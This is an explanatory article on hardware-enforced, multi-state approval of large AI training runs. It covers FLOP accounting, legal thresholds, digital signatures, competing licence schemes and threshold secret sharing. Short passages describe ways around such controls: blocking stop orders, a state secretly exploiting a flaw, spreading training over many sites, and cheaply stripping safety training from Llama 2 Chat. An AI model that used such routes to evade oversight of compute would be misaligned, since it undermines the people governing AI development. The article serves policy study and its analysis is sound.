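# Threshold cryptography and multi-state authorization of large AI training runs

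## Training runs, size limits and digital signatures

Multi-state authorization of AI training runs is a proposed form of international control in which the computation that produces a very large AI model could start only after several states had approved it, each using a cryptographic key. The chips that do the computing would check the approval themselves. Threshold cryptography is one way to share the key so that any m of its n holders (five of nine, say) can use it together, but a smaller group cannot. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists multiparty control of risky training runs among the ways to enforce rules on AI through hardware, and other authors have worked out parts of the idea. As of April 2026, nobody had publicly shown a working prototype of the whole system.

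Multi-state authorization of training runs draws on both AI policy and computer security. Ansari (2026) complains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that writers in the two fields seldom engage with each other's work. Readers need some background from each field, namely what a training run is, how people measure its size, and what a digital signature allows a machine to verify.

### Training runs and how to count them

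A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. Current AI models are very long lists of numbers, called weights, which start out random. Chips run a batch of text through the model, which predicts each next token (a fragment of a word). The chips then compare the predictions with the real text, calculate which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and make those changes. They repeat this with more batches for weeks or months.

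The unit of size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, which are the computer's version of decimals. FLOP is a total, like the kilometres of a journey. FLOP per second is a speed, and the two are easy to confuse because they look so alike in print. According to Sastry and colleagues, the total depends on the model's architecture and number of weights, the data and how often the developer reuses them, and the training algorithm. For many language models a short formula comes close. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give it as

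C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the total in FLOP, P the number of weights and D the number of tokens in training. A model with a trillion weights that trains on about 17 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

The same guidelines offer a second method, which starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. For Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, the Commission uses a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second. No cluster runs at its peak for long, because chips wait for data and for one another. If U is about 40%, each chip delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second.

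At that speed, a single chip would need almost 8,000 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and finish in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. A hundred thousand chips take about 29 days, though this is slightly optimistic because utilisation tends to fall as a cluster grows. Both calculations give a total of 2.9 million chip-days.

The largest models do not fit in the memory of one chip, so each chip holds a piece, and after every batch the chips must exchange and combine their results before any of them can continue. This requires very fast links, so developers normally put the chips close together in large data centres, which makes training easier to control. Sastry and colleagues point out that a cluster of thousands of specialised chips is hard to hide and draws a great deal of power, and that an owner can keep people away from a chip far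 more easily than from a dataset or an algorithm, which anyone can copy. This advantage is not permanent, and Ansari counts training spread over many sites among the main threats to control through hardware.

### Size limits in current law

Several laws already impose extra duties on training runs above a size limit, measured in FLOP. The FLOP count is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before a run begins.

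The European Union's AI Act sets its limit at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used in the example run. The consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, keeps that figure. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above the limit has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the limit or learning that it will, and must supply the evidence itself, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page.

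In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) set interim reporting limits of 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report any cluster in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which is about the peak capacity of 100,000 H100s. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). His own order of June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) contains no FLOP figure. It provides for a classified test of a model's hacking ability and a voluntary review before release. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory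 licence.

Several American states have their own laws. California's 2025 law, AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies above 10^26 operations. New York has since amended its law to follow California's definition of a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026); the amendments take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses 10^26 FLOP as one criterion among several, according to the International Trade Administration. The right threshold remains in dispute. In late November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American cutoff of 10^25, arguing that it would burden smaller developers, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported.

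These laws require notices, published safety plans and incident reports, but none makes a developer wait for permission before starting a run. They also rely on the developer's own count of operations. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical means of checking that a reported figure was accurate, or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how government bodies in California can verify what companies claim, but those checks concern risks and safeguards more than operation counts. The Californian legislature seems to have recognised this gap, since it told the state's Department of Technology to favour future definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

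Even an honest developer has considerable leeway in calculating the size of a training run. The European Commission accepts any estimation method whose result is, in the developer's best judgement, within 30% of the truth. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European limit, may have used 1.04 × 10^25. The total also depends on which computing is included. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computing used to generate all 100, unless the data are public. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. California's definition expressly adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run and has no comparable list of exclusions, so the same model could have different sizes under the two sets of rules.

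This imprecision is probably tolerable for a duty to notify. A developer near the line can send the notice anyway, and a wrong guess only adds some paperwork. It would matter much more if permission to start a run depended on the number. On 100,000 chips, 30% of a 10^26 run is nearly nine days of computing, so the developer would have a strong incentive to round down. That is one reason to move the check from a form into the hardware, which would then need a way to verify that an approval is genuine.

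### Hashes, keys and signatures

The first tool is the hash function, which takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a standard one, returns 256 bits. If someone alters a single comma in the file, about half of those bits change. Two files with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find a pair. Blind search would take around 2^128 attempts, about three trillion times the number of operations in a training run of 10^26 operations. A hash can therefore stand for a document. It also keeps the document private, unless outsiders can guess the contents and check their guess by hashing it.

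The second tool is the key pair. The owner picks a very large random number, the private key, and computes a public key from it. This computation is easy, but reversing it is infeasible with any known method on ordinary computers, so the owner can publish the public key without revealing the private key.

A digital signature ties the two tools together. The owner combines the private key with the hash of a message and gets a short string, the signature. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can test whether the three fit. The scheme that Claus Schnorr published in 1989 is among the simplest, and it is short enough to follow by hand. Everyone shares a prime number p, a base g, and a number q, which is how many steps the powers of g take to repeat when one keeps only remainders after division by p. The private key is x and the public key is X = g^x. To sign, the owner:

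1. picks a fresh random number r and computes R = g^r;
2. hashes R, X and the message together to get a number c;
3. computes s = r + c × x, keeping the remainder after division by q.

The signature is the pair R and s. The checker recomputes c from the message and accepts if g^s equals R × X^c. A genuine signature always passes because g^(r + cx) equals g^r × (g^x)^c.

As an example with small numbers, let p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2. If the private key is x = 7, the public key is the remainder when 2^7 = 128 is divided by 23, which is 13. If r = 3, then R = 2^3 = 8. Suppose the hash is c = 5. Then s is the remainder when 3 + 5 × 7 = 38 is divided by 11, which is 5. The checker computes 2^5 and 8 × 13^5, and both leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. If someone had altered the message, c would be different and the two results would no longer match. A forger would need a new s to make them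 match, and could not compute it without x. Anyone could find x by trial with numbers this small, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or do similar arithmetic on points of an elliptic curve with much shorter keys.

A valid signature shows that someone with the use of the private key signed this message, bit for bit. It does not show whether the owner or a thief used the key, whether the owner signed willingly, or whether the statements in the message are true. A signature carries no date unless the signer writes one into the message, and even then the device needs a reliable clock. A signature also stays valid, so anyone who has kept a copy of a signed message that amounts to "start" can present it again next year, unless the message contains something that makes it good only once.

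### From signed firmware to shared keys

A digital signature check can control what a physical device does, as it does in phones. A modern phone typically runs only firmware (the basic software that starts the device and operates its parts) signed by its maker. The maker keeps the private key secret and stores the public key, or a hash of it, in the chip at the factory, in memory that cannot be rewritten. When the phone is turned on, a small permanent program on the chip reads the next piece of software, hashes it and checks its signature against the stored key. If the check succeeds, that software runs and checks the next piece in the same way. If the check fails, the phone stops. Even an owner with physical access to the phone and the best tools cannot produce a valid signature without the private key.

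The arrangement works only if the chip resists tampering, because someone who could replace the built-in public key or remove the checking circuit would not need the private key. Ansari describes a similar design for AI chips by a researcher named Petrie, in which small circuits across the chip hold a public key in permanent memory, check signed licences against it, and block essential functions when there is no valid licence. Ansari says this kind of hardware still needs research and development.

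A phone's owner has to trust its maker, which gives the maker a power that governments have sought to use. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign special software that would help the FBI get past the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. The dispute was partly about Apple's signature, because the FBI could have hired programmers to write the software, but the phone would have accepted it only if Apple had signed it.

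Suppose every advanced AI chip carried the same public key, and a single state held the matching private key. That state could secretly approve its own training runs and reject everyone else's, and the chips would still accept its signatures. A rival would need to break into only one place to steal the key. The United States and China would each be unlikely to accept this arrangement if the other held the key.

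Giving several states copies of the signing key is riskier than giving it to one. If nine states each have the whole key, any of them can sign alone, and a thief only needs to steal it from the least careful. Giving each state its own key and requiring all nine signatures fixes this, but then a single refusal or lost key stops every large run in the world. An m-of-n rule falls between these two schemes. Any m of the n states can approve a run, and fewer than m cannot. A chip could apply the rule by storing nine public keys and counting valid signatures. Or it could store one public key, as a phone does, while the states hold shares of the private key and produce a single signature together without any of them having the whole key.

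## What the states would be signing

An m-of-n rule fixes how many states must sign, but not what they sign. They could sign a description of one training run, a weekly licence for every AI chip in the industry, a change to the rules that chips enforce, or a licence for a single chip. An operating licence is a signed permission that expires, and a chip without a current one stops or slows down. Writers often treat these different documents as one idea. Ansari, for example, discusses the approval of single runs and operating licences from several governments under one heading. The schemes for signing them differ most in what happens when a key holder stays silent.

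| Scheme | What the holders sign | If nobody signs | What one holder can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run approval, all must sign | One described training run | That run does not start; other work continues | Block any run, but start none |
| Weekly licence, three of three | Permission for every industrial AI chip | All of them stop within a week | Stop all of them, but not a chosen few |
| Rule approval, all must sign | A new version of the rules inside the chips | The old rules apply until they expire, then the chips lock | Block any new rule |
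| Any-state licence, one of several | Permission for particular chips | Those chips stop | Keep any chip running, but stop none |

The number of signatures a scheme requires also determines how many refusals can block approval. If any m of n holders can approve, n − m + 1 refusals are enough. With nine holders, that means five refusals if five signatures are required, one if all nine are required, and nine if only one is required.

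### One approval for each large run

Sastry and colleagues describe a "start switch" for the riskiest computations, which several parties would control together through digital votes and vetoes. The chips would run a workload only after all the parties had signed it. Such a signature is a run authorization, an approval for one described training run. In a domestic version, the parties could be regulators, independent auditors or an international body.

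Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, includes the same mechanism in a Secure Chips Agreement, a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only states that accepted international supervision of their AI developers could import the best chips. Multiparty control comes in the third of four phases, after a chip registry and audits of suppliers. It is meant partly to discourage smuggling, since a smuggled chip is of little use to a buyer who cannot get the approvals. The supply chain for these chips runs mainly through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If only those five held keys, China would have no more say than it has under American export controls.

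Belfield's plan for national regulators suggests what the signers might read before deciding. A developer would first submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about expected capabilities, information security and planned tests. Eventually, the regulator might have to approve the run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The workload looked manageable in 2024, when Belfield expected international rules to focus on five to ten companies, each doing only one or two frontier runs a year. That would mean five to twenty decisions a year.

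If a signer does not respond, the run does not start, but the chips remain free for other work. Once the run starts, the signers have no further control over it unless the approval expires partway through. Belfield therefore distinguishes multiparty control from remote enforcement, in which a chip needs a continuing certificate. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, similarly distinguish approval of one specific run from a licence for general use. They call such a licence, in effect, a remote off-switch.

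A state might also withhold its signature for reasons unrelated to safety. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a mutual veto on runs that would advance the frontier. They do not expect states to use it regularly. The veto would be valuable in bargaining, because states that lag behind in AI could use it to press the leaders to slow down or share their technology.

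### A weekly licence for the whole industry

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a much blunter scheme. Every industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that lets it keep running only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Buterin would prefer to make people legally liable for the harm their AI does, and offers the chip scheme in case liability is not enough.

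The signatures would not be tied to any device, so the same three would unlock every chip in the world. This means the bodies could not keep one data centre running while shutting down another. Buterin adds that the chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would make it hard to give them secretly to a favoured user.

No signer would examine a training run, and developers would not have to reveal any secrets. A run that takes 29 days on 100,000 chips would need at least four renewals. But if one body withheld its signature, every industrial AI chip would stop within a week, including those used to answer customers' questions or help doctors. Buterin wants this ability so that signers could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in a crisis, while people prepare. The remaining computing power would stay available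 because the scheme leaves out consumer hardware.

The all-or-nothing design is meant to stop governments from exempting their own militaries, as they usually do in safety laws. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. A legal order to shut down could easily include exemptions, but there is no practical way to grant one when the same signature works on every chip. Unlike export controls, the design also treats rivals equally. Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

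This scheme, like other operating licences, relies on expiry because a chip's owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block any order to stop. If the chip stops by default, blocking messages does not keep it running, so Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable form of remote off-switch.

### Approval of the rules

Aarne and Petrie propose that states sign rules instead of approving each training run. Their design places a guarantee processor, a security chip that checks signatures and enforces rules, in a sealed enclosure with each AI chip. The states would sign the processor's firmware. One rule might bar the chip from training a model above a certain size unless the model passes safety checks. Once the states had signed, the processor would apply the rule to everyone's runs, and no foreign official would need to see a developer's code.

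Such rules are hard to write. The processor would need a program that can tell a dangerous computation from a harmless one using only technical information on the chip, but whether a computation does harm often depends on what people do with the result. Aarne and Petrie accept that rules checked entirely on the chip may not be feasible for some time. They suggest combining a few firm prohibitions with an expectation that developers share verifiable test results for other powerful models.

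In the basic version, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign each new set of rules, which lasts for perhaps three months. If they cannot agree on a new set, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one, so one refusal leaves the old rules in place. The chips lock only if the group approves neither a new set nor an extension, and even then a fallback set of rules might allow small computations.

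This protects users from a sudden shutdown, but it lets the most risk-tolerant state limit how strict the rules can become. It could also give a state that cheats a lasting advantage. Suppose one state secretly finds a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules. If the others learn of the flaw and write a repair, they still need the cheating state's signature. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this possibility alone could make the arrangement unacceptable to key states.

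The difference between approving rules and approving runs is not always clear. Aarne and Petrie also describe a strict starting point, perhaps after a serious AI accident, in which the rules forbid all computations above a moderate number of FLOP and later versions add exceptions for particular types of work. Approving an exception narrow enough to fit only one run would in effect authorize that run.

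### A licence from any one of several states

Aarne and Petrie also suggest reversing the usual veto, so that any one of a set of major states could license a chip and it would stop only if all of them declined. This is meant to prevent abuse of the off-switch. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because it would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over everyone who imports their chips. With the reversed veto, an importer that lost US approval could seek a licence from another state in the set.

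The scheme could still work against people whom no major state will protect, such as terrorists or smugglers. It could also help when a government says it has lost chips that it may have moved to a secret data centre. If every state refuses to license the missing chips, they are useless to whoever has them. Confirming the refusals is difficult. A licence proves that someone issued it, but Petrie and colleagues note that it is technically harder for a state to prove that it has not issued one.

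The any-state licence does not restrain the major states, because each of them could license its own chips and train what it liked. A negotiator who asked only for "multi-state licensing" might therefore get either this scheme, in which no state can block a training run, or one that lets a single state block all of them.

### The case for shared control

The case for requiring approval for training runs assumes that a single actor can impose large risks on everyone, that shared keys prevent any one actor from deciding alone, and that states will accept the loss of freedom.

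To support the first premise, Sastry and colleagues cite an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and two co-authors about actions that any one of several people can take alone. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge the danger and go ahead. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of mistaking the same dangerous run for a safe one, the chance that at least one would start it would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real developers read much of the same research and would often make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but the risk would still grow with the number of developers.

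It is less certain that large training runs are dangerous enough to justify such control. Petrie and colleagues call the risks they discuss speculative to various degrees, and Sastry and colleagues say that multiparty control may be justified only in extreme scenarios. Requiring signatures for large runs also makes sense only if the danger comes mainly from those runs. A rule for runs above 10^26 FLOP would not have covered AlphaFold 2, which has superhuman skill at predicting the shapes of proteins but took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. Nor would it have covered the removal of safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which researchers did with one chip and $200.

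The second premise follows almost directly from the design, at least for chips that contain the mechanism. If the mathematics and the hardware are sound, a developer or state without enough signatures cannot start the run on those chips. It could still use older chips or build new ones without the restriction. Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links as a precedent. These locks on nuclear weapons open only when several authorized people act together, though all of those people serve one government.

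The protection a shared key offers also depends on how well each signer judges the run. Signers need to know the run's relevant features, some of which are commercial secrets. If the developer tells them too little, they cannot assess what they are authorizing, but if it tells them a great deal, a rival state learns how to build the model. Sastry and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, might solve this problem, but say that this needs more research.

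The third premise is the weakest. Aarne and Petrie defend it with a simple model of two rival blocs that have agreed to restrain AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, and winning an unrestrained race is worth w. A bloc that breaks the agreement first wins the race with probability q, but the race has a probability p of ending in a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both. Suppose for simplicity that losing is also worth 0. Breaking the agreement then has an expected value of

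(1 − p) × q × w

and a bloc does better to keep its word if this is less than 1. With w = 1.5 and q = 0.75, it should do so if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 11%. Aarne and Petrie give a similar figure, 10%, for the same values.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If a government values victory at twice the status quo, the risk of catastrophe has to exceed 33% before restraint is the better choice. Fast detection can support an agreement as much as fear of catastrophe does. If other states would notice cheating so quickly that q is only 0.55, then at w = 1.5 even a government that expects no catastrophe should keep the agreement.

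Aarne and Petrie give a reason to doubt their own scheme of signed rules. If states merely verify one another's conduct and one cheats, the others can drop their restraint at once. If signed rules bind everyone's chips, the honest states may have to spend time working out how to free their own hardware while the cheat builds a lead. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, provided it dealt with the risks. Leading states would also have to give up a large technological advantage to preserve the balance of power, and Aarne and Petrie expect them to prefer narrower promises, such as not undermining other countries' nuclear deterrents.

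By early December 2026, the United States and China had announced nothing close to shared approval of training runs. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a round in November, and to open a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). On 20 November, the US Treasury secretary said that Xi and Donald Trump had agreed to keep humans involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Verification is a more modest goal than joint control, but *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) says that finding practical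 arrangements acceptable to both sides will take further research and testing.

### The power of a veto

Shared keys prevent any one party from starting a training run alone, but if every party must sign, each can block the run. Sastry and colleagues warn that this could give every veto holder enormous power. They add that vetoes meant to protect the people affected by a decision have often blocked desirable progress, including progress towards the vetoes' own goals. A run intended to produce a safer model would need the same signatures, so any one party could block it too.

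A veto gives a state more bargaining power if the state can use it against a single company. Under run approval, a state could block a foreign company's run with little direct harm to itself and demand a trade concession in exchange for its signature. Under Buterin's weekly licence, it could not target one company. A government that persuaded one of the three bodies to refuse would also shut down its own industry, which should discourage refusals over small disputes. This deterrent would be weaker for a country with few AI chips, which would lose much less than the United States or China.

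Aarne and Petrie also set out the opposite view, that each major power should have a veto because AI development may affect humanity's survival. They think this would be more feasible if states could separate the chips that develop new AI from those that run existing systems. A refusal would then halt research while hospitals and businesses kept their AI services. That separation seems the best available answer to the objection, but it only limits the damage, and a state could still use its veto for leverage over its rivals' research. Requiring fewer signatures would remove the individual veto, but major states might then stay out for fear of the others combining against them.

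### Readiness and open questions

In April 2026, Ansari rated multiparty control of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four feasibility levels, for ideas with no clear path to implementation. No prototype existed. Ansari rated chip licences from a regulatory authority one level higher, even where they must withstand hostile states. Requiring several governments to take part in the decision adds further problems.

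Ansari lists four open questions, including who chooses the signatories and what to do when one does not respond. The schemes above each handle a missing response differently. As signatories, Sastry and colleagues want parties with an incentive to assess the risk accurately, which is hard to reconcile with giving seats to the most powerful states, since they are also the main competitors.

A third question is how much delay the approvals would add. Nearly all of it would come from governments, since a computer can check a signature in a fraction of a second. The delay could be expensive, because renting 100,000 H100 chips costs about $13 million a day at $5.60 per chip per hour, the price Sastry and colleagues used in early 2024. A developer could use the chips for other work while it waited, but would probably still plan its application months ahead.

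The remaining questions are who creates the keys, where each state keeps its own, and how the states replace a stolen one. Cryptographers have worked on parts of this problem, known as key management, since the 1970s.

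## Splitting a key among several holders

In a combinatorics textbook, C. L. Liu asked how eleven scientists could lock up secret papers so that any six of them could open the cabinet but no five could. With padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with this problem and gives the answer as 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. A rule of five out of nine states would need 126 locks and 70 keys per state, which is still impractical. Adi Shamir, then a cryptographer at MIT, replaced the locks and keys with one number per person, no longer than the secret itself.

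### Points on a curve

Shamir's method of secret sharing uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and m points determine a curve whose equation has no power of x above m − 1. Suppose a dealer wants any three of five states to be able to recover a secret number. The dealer draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and gives each state a different point elsewhere on the curve.

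Let the secret be 13. The dealer picks two random numbers, here 10 and 2, and writes

f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x^2

keeping only remainders after division by 17. State 1 gets f(1) = 25, which leaves 8. States 2 to 5 get 7, 10, 0 and 11. The remainders matter for secrecy. In ordinary arithmetic with positive whole numbers, state 1 would hold 25 and would know at once that the secret was no larger than that.

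Now states 1, 3 and 5 want the secret back. They could solve for the whole parabola, but they need only its value at x = 0, and a formula known as Lagrange interpolation gives that as a weighted sum of their shares. The weights depend on which states take part and are no secret. For state 1, the weight is

(3 × 5) / ((3 − 1) × (5 − 1)) = 15/8

Dividing by 8 here means multiplying by 15, because 8 × 15 = 120 leaves a remainder of 1. The weight is therefore 15 × 15 = 225, which leaves 4. The same calculation gives 3 for state 3 and 11 for state 5. The states add up

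4 × 8 + 3 × 10 + 11 × 11 = 183

and 183 leaves 13 after division by 17.

If states 1 and 3 try this without state 5, they can compute only 4 × 8 + 3 × 10 = 62, which leaves 11 after division by 17. The secret is therefore 11 plus 11 times the missing share. If that share is 0, the secret is 11; if it is 1, the secret is 5; if it is 2, the secret is 16. The 17 possible values of the missing share give 17 different secrets, all equally likely because the dealer chose the parabola at random, so the two states have learned nothing about the secret. A faster computer would not help them, although it might help someone forge a digital signature.

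If any m shares can recover the key, splitting it among 2m − 1 holders protects against both lost and stolen shares. Under a five-of-nine rule, a fire could destroy four shares and spies could copy four of the remaining five, and the owners could still recover the key while the spies could not. Shamir thought such schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". The dealer can also issue new shares from a different curve through the same secret, so that stolen old shares cannot be combined with new ones, or give an important holder several shares.

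George Blakley's *Safeguarding Cryptographic Keys* had presented a different construction a few months earlier, in which the secret is a point in space and each share is a plane through it (for m above 3, the equivalent of a plane in m dimensions). Three planes normally meet at one point, as two walls and a ceiling do in the corner of a room. Two planes meet in a line, and the secret could lie anywhere along it. Shamir's shares are somewhat more compact, and most later work builds on his scheme.

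In *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (1990), Gustavus Simmons of Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, treats both schemes as a generalization of the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Unlike officers in a missile crew or executives in a company, rival states have no common employer who can hand out the shares. For them, plain secret sharing has three weaknesses. Whoever creates the key and deals the shares knows the key. A state may receive a false share or hand one in. Once enough states have combined their shares, the whole key exists in one place.

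### False shares

*How To Share a Secret with Cheaters* (Tompa and Woll, 1988) showed that a state that submits a false share can learn the secret while the others get a wrong one. Suppose states 1, 3 and 5 announce their shares, and state 5 says 14 instead of 11. The weighted sum is now 216, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 17. State 5 knows that its weight is 11, so its lie added 3 × 11 = 33 to the sum, which is the same as subtracting 1 modulo 17. It adds the 1 back to get the secret, 13. State 5 only needed to know beforehand which states would take part, not what their shares were.

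With a signing key, the honest states would at least notice that they had recovered the wrong number, because they can compute the public key that belongs to it and compare that with the real one. By then, however, state 5 has the private key, and the others cannot tell which of the three lied. Extra shares can help, because secret sharing is closely related to the codes that correct errors in radio messages. Simmons cites a construction by McEliece and Sarwate in which m + 2s shares give the right answer even if s of them are false. Under a five-of-nine rule, this method could correct two lies only if all nine states took part.

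Tompa and Woll offer a repair that needs no extra participants. The dealer gives each holder a point at a random, secret position on the curve, instead of at 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uses a much larger prime. A false share then almost certainly produces a number outside the agreed range, so the others detect the lie. The liar could still learn the secret, so the dealer hides it at a random place in a long series of dummies, which the holders recover one by one. A liar can't tell in advance which round will produce the secret, so with 100 rounds the chance of lying for the first time in that round is about 1%.

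This all assumes that the dealer is honest. If the dealer gives state 4 a share of 1 instead of 0, nobody notices at first. Six of the ten groups of three include state 4, and each of them would recover a wrong key, while the other four would recover the right one. State 4 would appear to be sabotaging the process, when the dealer had secretly taken away its vote.

Cryptographers call the solution verifiable secret sharing. Early versions required the dealer and holders to exchange questions and answers. In *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Feldman (1987) found a way for each holder to check a share alone, using numbers that the dealer publishes once. He thought it could work even for sharing a secret among an entire nation.

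In the form that suits signing keys, the dealer uses the one-way calculation from Schnorr signatures, raising a base g to a power. The example needs a base whose powers repeat every 17 steps. The number 8 has this property if one keeps remainders after division by 103. The dealer raises 8 to each of the three numbers in the formula for the parabola, 13, 10 and 2, and publishes the results: 30, 93 and 64. State 2, whose share is 7, then calculates two things:

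8^7, which leaves 72

30 × 93^2 × 64^4, which also leaves 72

The two results match because multiplying powers of 8 adds their exponents, and 13 + 10 × 2 + 2 × 4 is f(2). If the dealer had sent 9 instead of 7, the first calculation would have given 76, and state 2 would have known that its share was bad. The same test works when the states hand in their shares. State 5's false share of 14 gives 34, but the published numbers give 23 for state 5, so everyone can see that state 5 lied.

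In Shamir's scheme alone, two shares reveal nothing, even to someone with unlimited computing power. The check weakens this guarantee, because anyone who could reverse the calculation could read the secret from the published 30. This is a real loss for most secrets but not for a signing key, because the published number is the public key, which every chip would store anyway.

Every state must also see the same published list, since a dealer who showed different lists to different states could deceive them all. Feldman assumes a broadcast channel that reaches everyone and outlines how to replace it with ordinary messages. The simplest method works if fewer than a third of the participants cheat. A more elaborate method, in which participants sign their messages, works if fewer than half cheat. With nine states, the first method can handle up to two cheats and the second up to four. Governments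 could also read the list aloud at a conference and print it in their official gazettes.

### A key without a dealer

Feldman's check lets holders detect bad shares, but the dealer still knows the key and can sign alone. Rival states would not give one another that power, and a neutral official who held it would be a prime target for espionage. *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes* (Ingemarsson and Simmons, 1991) observed that every earlier scheme depended on a party whom all the others trusted, and that commercial and international settings usually lack one.

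The scheme builds on a method already in use for vaults and weapons. Two controllers each secretly enter a random number into the lock, which adds the numbers to form its combination. Neither controller knows the combination, so both must return to open the lock. To let a large enough group open it without everyone present, each participant then splits their own number among the others by secret sharing. Each participant deals shares only of their own number, so nobody has to trust anyone else with the whole secret.

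Pedersen (1991), in *A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party*, combined this idea with Feldman's check, in what cryptographers now call distributed key generation. For a group of states, it would go as follows:

1. Each state picks a secret random number and raises g to that power. It publishes a commitment to the result, which works like a sealed envelope: the state can no longer change its choice, but the others cannot yet read it.
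2. When all the envelopes are in, the states open them and multiply the results together. The product is the public key. The matching private key is the sum of all the secret numbers, which no state knows.
3. Each state draws a random curve through its own secret number, publishes Feldman's check values for it, and privately sends every other state a signed point on the curve.
4. Each state checks the points it has received. If one fails, the state publishes it with the sender's signature as proof, and the procedure stops.
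5. Each state adds up the points it has received, including the one from its own curve. The total is its key share.

The last step works because the sum of several curves is another curve of the same kind, which crosses the axis at the sum of the secrets. Here is a two-of-three example, again using remainders after division by 17. The curves are straight lines because two holders are enough.

| Dealing state | Its line | Point for A (x = 1) | Point for B (x = 2) | Point for C (x = 3) |
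|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 3x | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| B | 9 + 5x | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 6 + 12x | 1 | 13 | 8 |
| Total | 2 + 3x | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The private key is 4 + 9 + 6 = 19, which leaves 2 when divided by 17. A and B could recover it by combining their totals with weights of 2 and −1, since 2 × 5 − 8 = 2, but no state or machine calculates the key during the procedure. No state has to trust the others' random numbers, because as long as one state's contribution is random and secret, the other states can't predict the sum.

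Pedersen assumes that most participants are honest, or more exactly that n is at least 2m − 1. A five-of-nine rule just meets this condition. Five dishonest states could break the procedure, but the rule would let those five approve any run they liked anyway. Under a seven-of-nine rule, which does not meet the condition, six dishonest states would have too few shares to learn the key, but the three honest states could not complete the procedure without them. Most research on verifiable sharing assumes an honest majority for this reason, according to *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, which proves that a variant is secure without this assumption. If states create a key once and use it for years, a failed attempt to create it is mainly a nuisance, since they can try again.

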